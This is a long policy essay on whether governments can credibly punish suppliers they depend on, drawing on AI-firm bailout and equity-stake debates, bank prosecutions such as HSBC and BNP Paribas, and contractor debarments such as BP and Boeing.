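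A list of suppliers can be misleading even for language models, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Claude showed. Several models may also run in the same company's data centres, so freezing that company could stop them all. The Bank of England warns that reliance on common technologies and providers is making financial firms more interconnected, and government departments may have the same problem.

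Spending is an even worse guide to dependence. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency. But a low price encourages officials to build their work around a product, and the resulting dependence becomes apparent only when they try to stop using it.

Britain buys from many of the same suppliers as the United States but is not their home country. A British minister deciding whether to enforce rules against one of them therefore has to consider how Washington might respond as well as how hospitals would cope.

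### Promises not to rescue AI firms

Officials have talked more about rescuing AI firms than about punishing them. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centres, but she withdrew her remark about a government backstop within hours. The White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

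In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. Large technology companies had by then committed to spending nearly $2.4 trillion on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming*). Sacks was talking about a single firm and Schmid about the industry, so both could be right. A government might let any one developer go bankrupt but still feel obliged to act if five were about to go bankrupt together.

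Democrats in Congress also want to rule out bailouts for AI firms. In October, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution under which failing AI firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy (Uniting Now, *HOUSE DEMOCRATS PROPOSE LETTING AI COMPANIES GO BANKRUPT*, 2026). In November, Senator Adam Schiff promised that no AI company would get a taxpayer-funded bailout, and he planned a similar resolution in the Senate (Political Wire, *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*, 2026).

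These promises not to rescue AI firms may not hold, because a later Congress could pass a rescue whatever an earlier resolution said. Schiff recalls that both parties reluctantly approved the bank bailout in 2008, when the alternative looked worse. The pledge might still help now if it made lenders more careful, since an industry with less debt would do less harm when it shrank. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer argues that policymakers should prepare before a crash to resist demands for a rescue.

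A pledge against bailouts could also make regulators more timid. If a heavy fine might bankrupt an indebted developer, a regulator that expects a rescue can impose it without fearing that the service will stop. A regulator that believes Schiff and expects no rescue may choose a smaller fine. A politician could therefore commit to refusing a rescue without committing to punish the firm.

A crash might also make the economy less reliant on AI investment while leaving ministries with fewer suppliers to choose from. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their weaker rivals, as happened after railway busts.

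### Government stakes in AI firms

Some politicians would rather have the government share in AI firms' profits. President Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting a 5% government stake in each leading company. The government had already acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

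The government would then own shares in the firms it polices, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A fine by itself would hardly matter, because a 5% owner would bear only $0.3 billion of a $6 billion fine, and the treasury would receive the whole amount. A fall in the share price could matter much more. If the firm were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion. An investigation that cut the share price by a quarter, roughly what Alibaba's shares lost between November 2020 and April 2021, would then cost the fund $12.5 billion. In the model of enforcement, punishing a breach was worth only 3 to the government.

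Governments already have a financial interest in firms' profits because they tax them. The American corporate tax rate is 21%, so the treasury's claim on a profitable firm's earnings is much larger than a 5% stake would give it. But tax comes from thousands of companies, and few people notice when one pays less. A fund with shares in five named firms would have a published value, and voters who expected payments from it might resent a regulator who lowered that value.

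Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. A stake might even help enforcement if it came with a board seat or the right to inspect records, because breaches by AI firms are hard to detect. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the firms may want insurance against regulation, among other things. If so, they would presumably prefer to give the government shares without board seats or inspection rights.

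The design of the fund would also affect which firms it protected. If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, it would recover part of its loss whenever an offender's customers moved to a rival. It would recover nothing if it held a stake only in OpenAI, and it would have a new reason to spare that company. Either kind of fund would discourage the government from adopting rules that lowered profits across the industry.

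### What would settle the question

None of these figures measures how long a government would need to replace a supplier, or what it would lose in the meantime. For each important service, officials could estimate three things: the harm per day without it (h), the number of days until a replacement works (T), and the one-off cost of switching (C). The public cost of suspending the supplier is then roughly

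L = C + h × T

Suppose a benefits office would lose $20 million a day without its AI system and would spend $50 million on switching to a replacement. If the replacement took 14 days, L would be $330 million. If it took 300 days, L would be just over $6 billion. If punishment were worth $3 billion to the government, as in the earlier model, a suspension would be credible if the replacement took less than about 147 days.

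The estimate has to cover the whole government. If twenty offices use the same supplier, their losses add up, and they may all have to wait for the same rival's computing power, which makes T longer for each. Officials should also check whether the replacement depends on the suspended firm's cloud or data. They would learn more from a practice switch than from a questionnaire, but no drill can show how investors would react, so financial dependence would remain uncertain.

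American agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. These could include how long each major system would take to replace, based on tests. Publishing short replacement times would strengthen the government's threats of enforcement. Officials would have a reason to keep long ones secret, but a supplier might guess from their silence that a system would take a long time to replace.

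## Whether governments punished banks they could not let fail

In September 2012, American prosecutors were considering whether to make HSBC, a British bank, plead guilty to serious crimes, and they had to guess quickly how much this would harm the public. British regulators warned them that a guilty plea could lead to a global financial disaster. The prosecutors settled for money and promises of reform, and Attorney General Eric Holder later admitted that the size of some banks made them hard to prosecute. Yet his Justice Department convicted two other huge banks less than two years after the HSBC settlement, and neither bank failed as a result.

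### How an indictment destroyed Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors had reason to be nervous. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, explains that the charge was so dangerous because a firm with a felony conviction could not audit public companies without a waiver from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the SEC would not promise. State regulators could also revoke Andersen's licences.

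Andersen's clients left before its trial was over. By the end of August, the firm had stopped auditing public companies, and its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, according to a timeline in the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

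Andersen's clients could leave so quickly because other auditors were ready to take them. One rival, Deloitte & Touche, hired about 2,000 of Andersen's workers. Companies were still audited, but thousands of people who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs. The collapse also left four large audit firms instead of five, which made the next one harder to punish. When KPMG, one of the four, faced prosecution for creating fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled instead. KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and permanently closed its private tax practice.

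### What deferred prosecution is

KPMG's settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file a charge in court, then put the case on hold while the company pays, reforms itself and usually admits what it did. They drop the charge if the company keeps its promises and can go ahead with the case if it doesn't. In a non-prosecution agreement, they never file a charge. Neither agreement is a conviction, so the company avoids most of the automatic penalties that frightened Andersen's clients. In *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?* (New Rambler Review), the legal scholar Richard McAdams traces deferred prosecution to a scheme for first-time juvenile offenders in 1930s Brooklyn.

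Andersen asked for such an agreement in 2002. It had received one in 1996 over an earlier fraud, but this time it refused to admit guilt as a firm, and the talks failed.

In the model of enforcement, deferred prosecution lowers L, the harm to the public, but it relies on the threat of the same prosecution that everyone was trying to avoid. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, the legal scholar Samuel Buell argues that prosecutors must be willing to bring charges when they cannot reach an orderly settlement, whatever the consequences. Otherwise companies would face no credible risk of criminal liability.

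### The HSBC case

From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug cartels laundered at least $881 million through the American bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Other parts of the group helped customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions hide their names in payment messages. The group ignored concerns that the American bank's compliance staff had raised about this since 2001.

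In December 2012, HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.9 billion in all. It also accepted a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and a monitor. It had already replaced almost all of its senior management and taken back bonuses from its top compliance officers. Prosecutors did not charge any HSBC employee.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. On a call on 4 September 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering asking for a guilty plea. This took aback the officials from Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) on the call. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting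 such an important bank could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

The next day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks in the United States, explained that a guilty plea would require it to consider a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. It could not rule out holding one. The FSA called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and warned that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a disaster. Two months later, Holder offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement.

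Holder gave HSBC until 14 November to accept or reject the offer, but the bank kept negotiating until December and won changes. Under the first version, executives who failed on compliance would lose their whole bonus for the year. The final version covered only senior executives and made that loss possible rather than automatic.

In March 2013, US Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a criminal charge might harm the economy. After an outcry, he told a House committee in May that banks were "not too big to jail" and that prosecutors would bring any case they could prove.

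The staff report concludes that Holder misled Congress in May and that fear for the financial system decided the HSBC case. Republican staff wrote it while investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never adopted it. The staff had no Justice Department records because the department refused to hand them over. The Treasury emails show prosecutors considering a guilty plea, asking about its consequences and then dropping the idea, but do not record their reasons. Still, the conclusion about HSBC is plausible. When the settlement was announced, Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's Criminal Division, said the goal was not to bring HSBC down or to harm the economy (Los Angeles Times, *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*).

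Nobody seems to have measured the danger properly. David Cohen, a Treasury official, testified that prosecutors had asked the Treasury for an assessment but that it could not give a meaningful one. The most alarming forecasts came from HSBC's home government, which had its own reasons to protect the bank. Much of the danger also depended on what American officials would do. A guilty plea would have looked far less risky if the OCC had been able to promise that HSBC would keep its charter.

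Garrett's *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016) reports that several years after the agreement, the monitor still found HSBC's compliance inadequate and had met outright resistance, including in the bank's American investment banking arm. Prosecutors nevertheless let the agreement expire in December 2017 and dropped the charges.

### Garrett's data on corporate prosecutions

The best evidence on whether HSBC's treatment was typical comes from a register of corporate offenders built by Brandon Garrett, a law professor, with Jon Ashley. The government had no public register, so they compiled theirs mostly by hand from federal court records. Some settlements were secret, and it took a lawsuit to obtain several dozen of them.

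By 2017 the register covered 3,028 cases from the previous 25 years. Private companies, most of them small, pleaded guilty in 89% of their cases, compared with only 47% for large public companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *UVA Law Professor Launches Corporate Crime Database*. Banks rarely pleaded guilty, and Garrett found only four bank convictions between 2001 and 2012. Fines on public companies in those years averaged 0.04% of their market value, which would be $400 million for a company worth $1 trillion. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in only 23 of the 66 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with financial institutions from 2001 to 2014, and those charged were typically junior.

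These figures fit the view that dependence weakens enforcement, but they don't prove it. McAdams points out that nobody knows how much corporate crime there is or how often the authorities detect it, so nobody can say what size of fine would deter it. A settlement that looks lenient may also be the best that prosecutors could get. They might have lost at trial, or they might have traded a conviction for more money or deeper reforms.

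Size is also a poor measure of dependence. *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tougher enforcement, lists companies that received deferred or non-prosecution agreements in 2024. They include the auction site eBay and a Las Vegas casino, whose failure would not threaten the financial system. Large companies can afford better lawyers and longer investigations, and they have more shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Some of the gap between large and small firms would probably remain even if the government needed none of them.

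Politics also affects enforcement. In *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, Garrett (2020) counted 71 prosecutions of financial institutions in the last 20 months of the Obama administration and 17 in the first 20 months of the Trump administration. The difficulty of replacing banks did not change enough to explain this fall. Part of it must reflect the end of a one-off programme that had settled tax cases with scores of Swiss banks, but Garrett also found that the Justice Department had softened its policies. Foreign bribery cases held up better, perhaps because they had their own unit of specialised prosecutors. This gives some support to the idea that enforcement needs dedicated staff.

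The decline has continued and extends beyond banks. By Public Citizen's count, federal prosecutors convicted 304 companies in 2000 and 80 in the 2024 fiscal year, and most of the 80 had fewer than 50 employees. *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026) reports that 2025 had fewer white-collar prosecutions than any year since at least 1986. Prosecutions have fallen for companies of every size, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the government is afraid to prosecute the largest ones.

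### Guilty pleas that left the licences alone

From 2014, American authorities imposed sanctions on large banks that they had avoided with HSBC.

| Bank | Offence | Criminal case | Limit on its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Failing to stop money laundering, breaking sanctions | Deferred prosecution in 2012, with penalties of $1.9 billion | None |
| Credit Suisse | Helping Americans evade tax | Guilty plea in 2014, with penalties of $2.6 billion | None |
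| BNP Paribas | Breaking sanctions | Guilty plea in 2014, with penalties of $8.97 billion | One-year ban on clearing some dollar payments |
| Wells Fargo | Opening accounts without customers' permission | Deferred prosecution in 2020, with penalties of $3 billion | Cap on assets, 2018 to 2025 |
| TD Bank | Failing to stop money laundering | Guilty plea in 2024, with penalties of $3.1 billion | Cap on the assets of its American banks |

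BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, is the closest comparison with HSBC. Like HSBC, it was a foreign bank that had moved money for countries under sanctions, and Bloomberg's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.97 Billion in U.S. Sanctions Plea Deal* reports that its case reached the highest levels of French and American diplomacy. Unlike in HSBC's case, prosecutors insisted on a guilty plea. Regulators took part in both settlements, and BNP Paribas (2014) lists the Federal Reserve and New York's banking regulator among the parties to its own. Garrett told Corporate Crime Reporter that large companies had survived guilty pleas partly because regulators helped negotiate the deals and made sure the consequences were not catastrophic.

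New York's regulator also made 13 people leave BNP and barred the bank for a year from clearing dollar payments for its oil and gas finance business. The ban began six months after the settlement, and while it lasted BNP could send the payments through another bank. Its customers could therefore still pay for their oil, while BNP bore the cost and embarrassment of relying on a competitor. A regulator could suspend part of an AI firm's business in the same way, delaying the start to give customers time to move.

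Lincoln Daily News reported that BNP's shares rose about 4% on the morning after the deal. HSBC's shares had also risen on the day of its settlement. Investors had apparently feared something worse, which suggests they did not think the authorities' threats were empty.

A sceptic could answer that prosecutors became willing to convict banks only once a conviction did little damage. The case of UBS, a Swiss bank, gives this some support. UBS signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements in 2009, 2011 and 2012, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013. In 2015 prosecutors declared that UBS had broken the 2012 agreement, which concerned the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The breach exposed UBS to prosecution for the LIBOR offence, so it agreed to plead guilty and paid $203 million, much less than other banks agreed to pay in the currency-rigging cases of the same year. In Ayres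 and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, penalties grow when an offender repeats the offence, but UBS's penalties did not reliably grow.

The fall in L may not be the only reason for the change after 2012. The euro area's debt crisis had eased by 2014, so a shock to a European bank was less frightening. Holder's testimony had also made leniency embarrassing, which raised R, the value the government placed on punishing the next bank.

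Prosecutors may have overestimated the danger from the start. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used Garrett's data to follow public companies after conviction and found that none had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Markoff concludes that prosecutors should convict more companies. But the sample excluded Andersen, which was a partnership, and prosecutors had probably steered the companies they thought most fragile towards deferred prosecution. The later guilty pleas are better evidence because they came from banks that people had feared to convict.

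### Caps on growth

The Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, punished Wells Fargo without a conviction. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management. The shares fell by about 9% on the next trading day, though the whole market also fell that day.

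The cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted until June 2025. Over roughly the period it was in force, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's hardly changed. Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts, and those it could not lend to could usually borrow elsewhere. When small businesses urgently needed loans during the pandemic in 2020, the Federal Reserve exempted emergency loans from the cap but left the rest of it in place. Regulators have less reason to abandon a penalty altogether if they can relax it where it hurts the public.

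In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and the OCC also capped the total assets of its two American banks at $434 billion. TD kept its charters and its branches stayed open, although McAdams had written ten years earlier that any bank convicted of money laundering would lose its charter.

TD's offence was similar enough to HSBC's to suggest that a guilty plea was also possible in 2012. However, TD's American business mostly served households and local companies, whereas HSBC moved dollars around the world, so a guilty plea from TD was probably less risky.

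### What lenders expected

The interest rates banks pay are another measure of whether governments can let them fail, because lenders accept a lower rate if they expect the state to rescue a bank. A bank that borrows $1 trillion at a rate 0.3 percentage points lower saves $3 billion a year, which is more than HSBC paid in its 2012 settlement.

Economists usually estimate this advantage by comparing what large and small banks of similar risk pay to borrow, or by comparing credit ratings with and without expected state support. Neither method is precise. Large banks may borrow more cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easier to sell. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton estimate that the advantage of the largest American financial firms averaged about 0.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2012 and exceeded one point in 2009. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that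 the advantage was worth $15 billion to $70 billion a year to large American banks in 2011–12, and $90 billion to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area.

Reforms after 2008 seem to have reduced the borrowing advantage that large banks get when lenders expect a government rescue. Banks now have to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, and new rules let authorities impose losses on bondholders (a "bail-in"). The US Government Accountability Office ran 42 statistical models in 2014, and many of them suggested that the advantage had shrunk or even reversed by 2013. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu also found that lenders had come to think a rescue of the largest American banks much less likely. Lenders had not ruled out a rescue, and the American government gave them some reason not to in 2023, when it protected all depositors at two failed regional banks.

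A prosecutor has less to fear from charging a bank if they believe it could fail without wrecking the economy. The fall in the advantage is therefore consistent with the tougher sanctions after 2014, but it does not show that one caused the other.

### How far an AI firm resembles a bank

Banks are unusually fragile because they lend out most of their depositors' money for years but promise to return it on demand. A rumour can bring down even a sound bank if enough people believe it. A bank facing a run sells assets cheaply, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks, and the banks that lent to it lose some of their money. Officials feared that indicting HSBC would start a run and spread losses to other banks, even if no court ever closed HSBC.

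An indictment should be less dangerous for an AI firm than for a bank. An AI firm has no depositors, so its customers would gain nothing by leaving before everyone else did, and its model would still work the next day. In the United States, it also has no charter that a conviction would automatically endanger. But a firm that depended on new loans to pay for its data centres could still get into trouble if the charges scared lenders.

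The harm from a suspension, however, depends on whether rivals can supply the same service, and banks may be easier to replace than AI firms. A dollar is the same at any bank, which is why BNP could send its payments through a competitor, but AI models are less interchangeable. Andersen's clients also found new auditors within months, but auditors follow common standards that AI models lack.

Regulators also know much more about banks than about AI firms. Examiners work inside the largest banks, and every bank already reports its total assets. For AI firms, officials would first have to decide whether a cap should apply to computing power, customers or revenue, and then find a way to check it. Above all, the bank regulators who helped arrange guilty pleas had decades of experience and the power to decide what would happen to a bank's licence. No American agency has comparable authority over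 AI developers.

### Which view the banking record favours

Banking provides the strongest support for the view that preparation can make enforcement credible. Prosecutors backed away from seeking a guilty plea in 2012, when nobody could say what would happen to HSBC's charter, but insisted on one in 2014, after regulators had helped settle such questions. Wells Fargo's asset cap lasted more than seven years because it hurt the bank far more than the public.

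The argument that dependence makes threats empty still holds for the harshest penalties. None of these banks lost its licence, and it is doubtful that the authorities would have revoked one. The argument that firms need the state at least as much as the state needs them helps to explain why BNP paid nearly $9 billion. A global bank can hardly do business without access to dollars, and American regulators could restrict that access.

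The Justice Department's files on HSBC would show whether prosecutors made their decision because they feared for the economy, or whether that fear only supported a decision they had made for other reasons. Files on dropped cases would help even more, since a register of settlements omits most of them. Researchers could then compare banks that had committed similar offences but differed in how easily others could replace them.

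It is unclear whether the milder penalties deterred misconduct. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that deferred prosecution agreements were associated with less criminal conduct being punished later, but that firms with these agreements were more likely to break regulations afterwards than firms that had pleaded guilty. The first result is hard to interpret because punished crime also falls when prosecutors stop looking for it.

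The hardest case would be a serious crime by a very large bank in the middle of a financial crisis, when L is at its highest. The guilty pleas of 2014 and 2024 and both growth caps came in calmer years.

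## Whether governments punish contractors they cannot replace

The American government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, and it can deny new ones to companies that have broken the law. It often does this to small firms but seldom to large ones. In 2012 it barred BP, one of the biggest suppliers of fuel to its armed forces, from new contracts, but it later made an exception for a Romanian airport where only BP could refuel its aircraft.

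### How a supplier becomes hard to replace

Vendor lock-in usually builds up through decisions that each make sense at the time. For example, a benefits office might buy software for handling claims. The supplier stores the claims in its own file format, and the office's other systems exchange data with the software through the supplier's interface, so a rival would have to convert the files and rebuild those connections. Staff learn the software and write their manuals around it. Security officials have to approve the software before it can hold citizens' records. Approval can take many months, and a new supplier would have to start the process again.

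The supplier then offers a bundle of claims software, email and security tools at one price. After that, dropping the claims software saves little, because the office still pays for the rest. Moving years of records out of the supplier's cloud may cost extra. The office's programmers retire or find other jobs, until nobody is left who could run an older system or judge whether a rival's bid is realistic.

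Lock-in lets the supplier charge more. Suppose leaving would cost the office $30 million and a new contract would run for five years. The current supplier could then charge up to $6 million a year more than an equally good rival before the office would save money by switching.

When a government considers suspending a supplier, delay can matter more than the cost of switching. The public loss from a suspension is roughly L = C + h × T, where C is the one-off cost of switching, h is the harm per day and T is the number of days until a replacement works. Converting files and retraining staff mostly increase C, while security approval and lost skills mostly increase T. A government with plenty of money may therefore still be unable to drop a supplier this year.

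In a 1993 paper on federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s, the economist Shane Greenstein found that agencies tended to buy again from the same company, even after he allowed for other reasons why an agency and a company might suit each other. Agencies also avoided machines incompatible with those they already had. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. That figure includes private customers, and some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied.

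### Microsoft's free upgrades

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board could recommend changes but not impose penalties, and agencies kept buying from Microsoft.

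In November 2024, the news organisation ProPublica described how that reliance had grown. After an earlier wave of hacking, Microsoft promised the White House $150 million of technical services in 2021. It also let agencies try its more expensive security products for free and sent consultants to install them. Removing the products would then have taken a lot of work, so agencies began to pay when the free period ended. Former employees said that Microsoft had intended this. The company said it had only been responding to an urgent government request for better security.

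The case is weak evidence that dependence protects lawbreakers, since poor security is not necessarily an offence. It is better evidence of how L can rise after a failure, because agencies responded to a security problem by buying more from their existing supplier. In September 2025, Microsoft offered its AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to a year to agencies that had its top office package.

### How suspension and debarment work

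Suspension temporarily excludes a company from new federal contracts during an investigation or court case. Debarment lasts longer, usually up to three years, and requires stronger proof, such as a conviction. Under Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a suspending and debarring official in one agency makes the decision, which normally binds the whole executive branch. When several agencies have an interest in a case, an interagency committee decides which one leads.

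The official considers how serious the misconduct was, whether the company reported it, and whether it has punished those responsible. The company must then show that the government can now trust it. It may keep its eligibility by signing an administrative agreement, under which it might accept an outside monitor or remove certain managers. Agencies signed 47 of these agreements in fiscal year 2023, according to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress*.

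Exclusion can be gradual and partial. Agencies may let existing contracts continue, but normally cannot extend them or add new work. The effect therefore grows as contracts expire, which makes exclusion more like Wells Fargo's asset cap than a shutdown. Officials can also limit a debarment to one division or one type of product.

An excluded company can still receive new work if the agency's head finds a "compelling reason" and puts it in writing. The Agriculture Acquisition Regulation's *409.405 Effect of listing* says such a reason exists when refusing to deal with the company would seriously harm the department's programmes and prevent it from carrying out its mission. This test is close to a comparison of L with R, the value of carrying out the punishment. But each agency sees its own L clearly, while much of R goes to the rest of the government.

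POGO, a group that monitors federal contracting, reports that the Pentagon issued only 14 such waivers in fiscal years 2009 to 2011. The army issued seven of them, all for Agility, a Kuwaiti logistics company suspended in November 2009 after prosecutors accused it of defrauding the military over food supplies. An army official wrote that nobody could replace Agility in time to supply troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The waivers extended Agility's work temporarily, in one case for two months and in another for eight, but did not end its suspension.

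The small number of waivers is hard to interpret, because an official who expected to need many of them might never suspend the company. The public record is also incomplete. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2012 that the Pentagon had not been sending its waiver notices to the office that was supposed to publish them. Civilian agencies do not have to publish theirs, according to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Compelling Reasons Determinations*.

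### The argument that some firms are too big to debar

Stevenson and Wagoner (2011) argue in *FCPA Sanctions* that the government depends too heavily on a few large companies to exclude them from federal contracts. The paper focuses on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. They write that companies can treat a fine under this law as a cost of doing business, whereas losing all federal contracts would frighten a firm that depends on them. Officials hold back, they argue, because exclusion would reduce the number of bidders, raise prices and put people out of work, and because replacing the contractor on some very large projects would be almost impossible.

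Stevenson and Wagoner cite the Project On Government Oversight's finding that officials excluded only one of the 43 largest contractors from federal contracting between 1990 and 2002, and only for five days, although many of them had repeatedly broken the law. Their main example is BAE Systems, a British arms company that pleaded guilty in March 2010 and paid about $400 million. Within a year it had won more than $6 billion of federal contracts.

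Prosecutors had charged BAE with false statements, not bribery. Stevenson and Wagoner think this shielded the company from debarment. The choice of charge did help BAE avoid a European rule that excludes companies convicted of corruption. But American rules also list false statements as a ground for debarment, so American officials could have debarred BAE and did not. One possible reason is that the government depended on the company. Another is that the crimes involved the British parent company and not its American subsidiary, according to the Justice Department.

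Debarment for foreign bribery is rare. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the "Too Big to Debar" Problem a Problem?* discusses a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 2 of 427 cases led to debarment. Many of those cases involved individuals, whom governments could presumably have done without, so dependence cannot explain most of the 425 cases without debarment.

### Who loses access to contracts

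Small firms make up most of the companies on the US government's exclusion list. Robbins (2016), in *A Deep Dive Into FY 2016 Suspension, Debarment Stats*, found that at least 90% of the American businesses excluded by the Pentagon were small, as were 84% of those excluded by the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, still found a wide gap between small and large firms, though they had to estimate firms' sizes from public information. They called the overall number of exclusions "shockingly low".

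Pentagon suspensions appear to have fallen mostly on small firms as early as the 1980s. Of the 112 firms suspended in fiscal years 1983 to 1985, GAO (1987) identified 40 as small and thought another 67 probably were. The Pentagon replied that size was irrelevant because it based most suspensions on indictments. But prosecutors may consider a company's contracts when they choose the charges, so size could still affect which firms are suspended.

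Most businesses are small, so most excluded businesses would be small even if officials treated everyone alike. These percentages therefore do not show that the government spares firms because it needs them. Robbins, a former Air Force debarring official, also infers that large companies avoid exclusion by approaching officials early and showing them new ethics programmes. A family business may not know it can do this.

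Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, offer stronger evidence. They found that when news of a fraud investigation broke, the largest defence contractors lost less of their market value than smaller ones did, and kept more of their government business afterwards. The difference in share prices may be partly because one tainted contract matters less to a large company. The difference in later government business is harder to explain that way, but it could result from either the contractors' influence in Washington or the government's dependence on them.

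### How the government punished BP

The government can punish an important supplier, as it did BP. In fiscal year 2009 BP provided 11.7% of the fuel the Pentagon bought, more than any other company, the Press Herald reported. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes. Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency temporarily barred it from new federal contracts, the agency announced in *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012).

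BP's federal awards fell from $2.51 billion in fiscal year 2012 to $31 million the next year, when it also lost $685 million of planned orders (Salant and Miller, 2014, *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors*). The Pentagon also let several of BP's fuel contracts expire before buying the agreed minimum, although agencies usually extend contracts in that situation. It bought fuel from other companies instead.

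The exception was the Romanian airport, Mihail Kogălniceanu, which American military aircraft used regularly. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* explained that BP's aviation business was the only company refuelling aircraft there. An earlier waiver allowed the agency to buy BP's fuel without a contract where there was no other seller, but buying this way cost 25 cents more per gallon and did not guarantee a supply. In August 2013 the agency approved a new three-year contract, which it expected to cost about $17.4 million.

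The BP case is unusually clean evidence that replaceability matters, because the company, the offence and the suspension were the same at every airport, and the government gave way where it had no other supplier. The waiver also did little to weaken deterrence, since BP still lost most of its federal business.

The ban was probably easier to impose because the EPA, which is not a major buyer of jet fuel, led the case. The Pentagon had signed three contracts with BP, originally worth $2.15 billion, between May and September 2012, two years after the spill. If the Pentagon had made the decision, the ban might have come later or not at all. Even the EPA did not act quickly against the whole group, since two BP companies already had pollution convictions from 2007 and 2009. The EPA (2014) resolved those convictions in the agreement that ended the ban.

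BP signed that agreement on 13 March 2014, after nearly 16 months, and could bid successfully for drilling rights in the Gulf the following week. In November 2016, a BP subsidiary won a $559 million fuel contract for which the Pentagon had received 14 bids (Clemens, 2016, *BP Subsidiary Wins $559M US Military Fuel Supply Contract*), an unusually large number for a military product.

### Boeing in 2003 and 2025

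The Air Force punished Boeing's rocket business in 2003 after finding that employees had obtained thousands of pages of documents from a rival, Lockheed Martin, during a competition for satellite launches. It suspended the responsible units for about 20 months and took away seven launches worth roughly $1 billion. It could do so because Lockheed had a suitable rocket, which the Air Force had helped to pay for. POGO reports that the Air Force still waived the suspension at least twice for national defence.

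In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses. For almost a decade afterwards, the Air Force had no other company that could launch its most important satellites. A government can therefore pay for an alternative supplier and later lose it when its own competition authorities allow a merger.

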